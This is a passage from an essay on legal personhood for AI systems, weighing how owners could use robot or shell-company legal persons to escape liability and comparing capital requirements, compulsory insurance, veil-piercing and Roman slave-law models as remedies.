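The gap may also be smaller than Brensing suggests. Under the kind of strict liability Orts proposes, the manufacturer of the driverless car would pay the victim, and no new legal person would be needed. Brensing replies that responsibility becomes only formal when it falls on people who made no real decision. This is a fair objection to blaming them, but insurers and manufacturers routinely pay for accidents that nobody chose.

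### Shielding the people who profit

Chesterman raises the main objection to making AI systems legal persons, which is that the people who profit from them could use them to avoid liability. Suppose one of a delivery firm's pavement robots causes injuries that cost 2 million euros. If the law holds the owner liable, the firm pays. But if each robot is a legal person with 20,000 euros of its own, and passes its earnings to the firm every month, the robot owes the 2 million euros and pays only 20,000. The victims bear the other 1.98 million, and the firm keeps the earnings.

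LoPucki makes this objection to companies run by algorithms, which he thinks would help people evade responsibility. President Milei of Argentina, by contrast, argued in the Financial Times that companies run by AI would be useful only if their liability was limited, according to Paul, Weiss. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that legal status for such companies could give AI a "master key" to the financial, economic and political systems.

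Owners have used ordinary companies in the same way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. The owner had divided his cabs among ten corporations, each with two cabs, and insured each cab for only the legal minimum of $10,000. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable merely because the corporation could not cover the injuries, and said that requiring more insurance was up to the legislature. A ban on AI personhood would not stop the delivery firm from putting each robot into a separate company. A rule like the one in Ohio's bill, which makes the owner or user responsible for harm, addresses the problem more directly, although the owner might itself be a company with no money.

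One reply to the objection is to require AI systems with legal personality to hold capital. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whom Brensing quotes, say that AI agents with legal personhood would need assets in their own name that a court could seize. If each robot had to hold 500,000 euros, the victims would get 25 times as much as before but would still lose 1.5 million. A legislator could raise the requirement to 2 million, but fifty robots would then tie up 100 million euros, most of which would never be paid out.

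Compulsory insurance is cheaper because it pools the risk. If one robot in a thousand causes a 2-million-euro accident each year, the expected cost is 2,000 euros per robot, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer also has a reason to refuse cover for dangerous robots. Insurance addresses the worry about victims well, but it does not require the robot to be a legal person, just as car insurance does not require the car to be one.

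A court could also lift the veil, which means disregarding the legal person and holding the people behind it liable. The Commission's expert group expected claimants to try to pierce the "electronic veil" if robots became persons. But judges rarely do this. Since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), English courts have lifted the veil mainly when someone deliberately uses a company to evade an existing obligation. The delivery firm set up its robots before the accident, so it had no such obligation to evade. Veil-lifting is even less useful against Nora's company once she has left, because there is nobody behind it to hold liable.

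Brensing's holding company is meant to give victims somebody to hold responsible. But limited liability would protect it from the operating company's debts unless it guaranteed them or a statute made it liable. If the holding company is solvent and guarantees the debts in full, victims are as well off as if it owned the robot directly. The operating company is then useful for keeping separate accounts and contracts, but it no longer limits anyone's losses. Brensing also points to rules in the EU and the United States that make companies disclose their ultimate owners, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the American rule.

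David Gunkel, a professor who writes about ethics and technology, told Boise State Public Radio (2026) that some European scholars want to revive Roman slave law, which treated slaves as both persons and things. The idea makes him uncomfortable. Under Roman law, a slave could trade with a fund that the master had set aside, and the master was normally liable for the resulting debts up to the value of the fund plus whatever he had gained from the transaction. If a similar rule for robots covered accidents as well as contracts, people harmed by a robot could recover earnings that the firm that owned it had already taken. The robot would still be a thing in law, so lawmakers would not need to decide whether robots have interests.

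Even full compensation might not make AI systems behave more carefully. Fines and damages influence an ordinary company largely because its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. Scott Caravello, a host of the Paul, Weiss podcast, asks whether people would be satisfied if a company run by AI just shut down the responsible agent and started a new one. A program with no interests does not mind losing money or being replaced, although its designers could build it to avoid fines. AI Frontiers considers it an open question whether legal incentives would affect an AI system's behavior.
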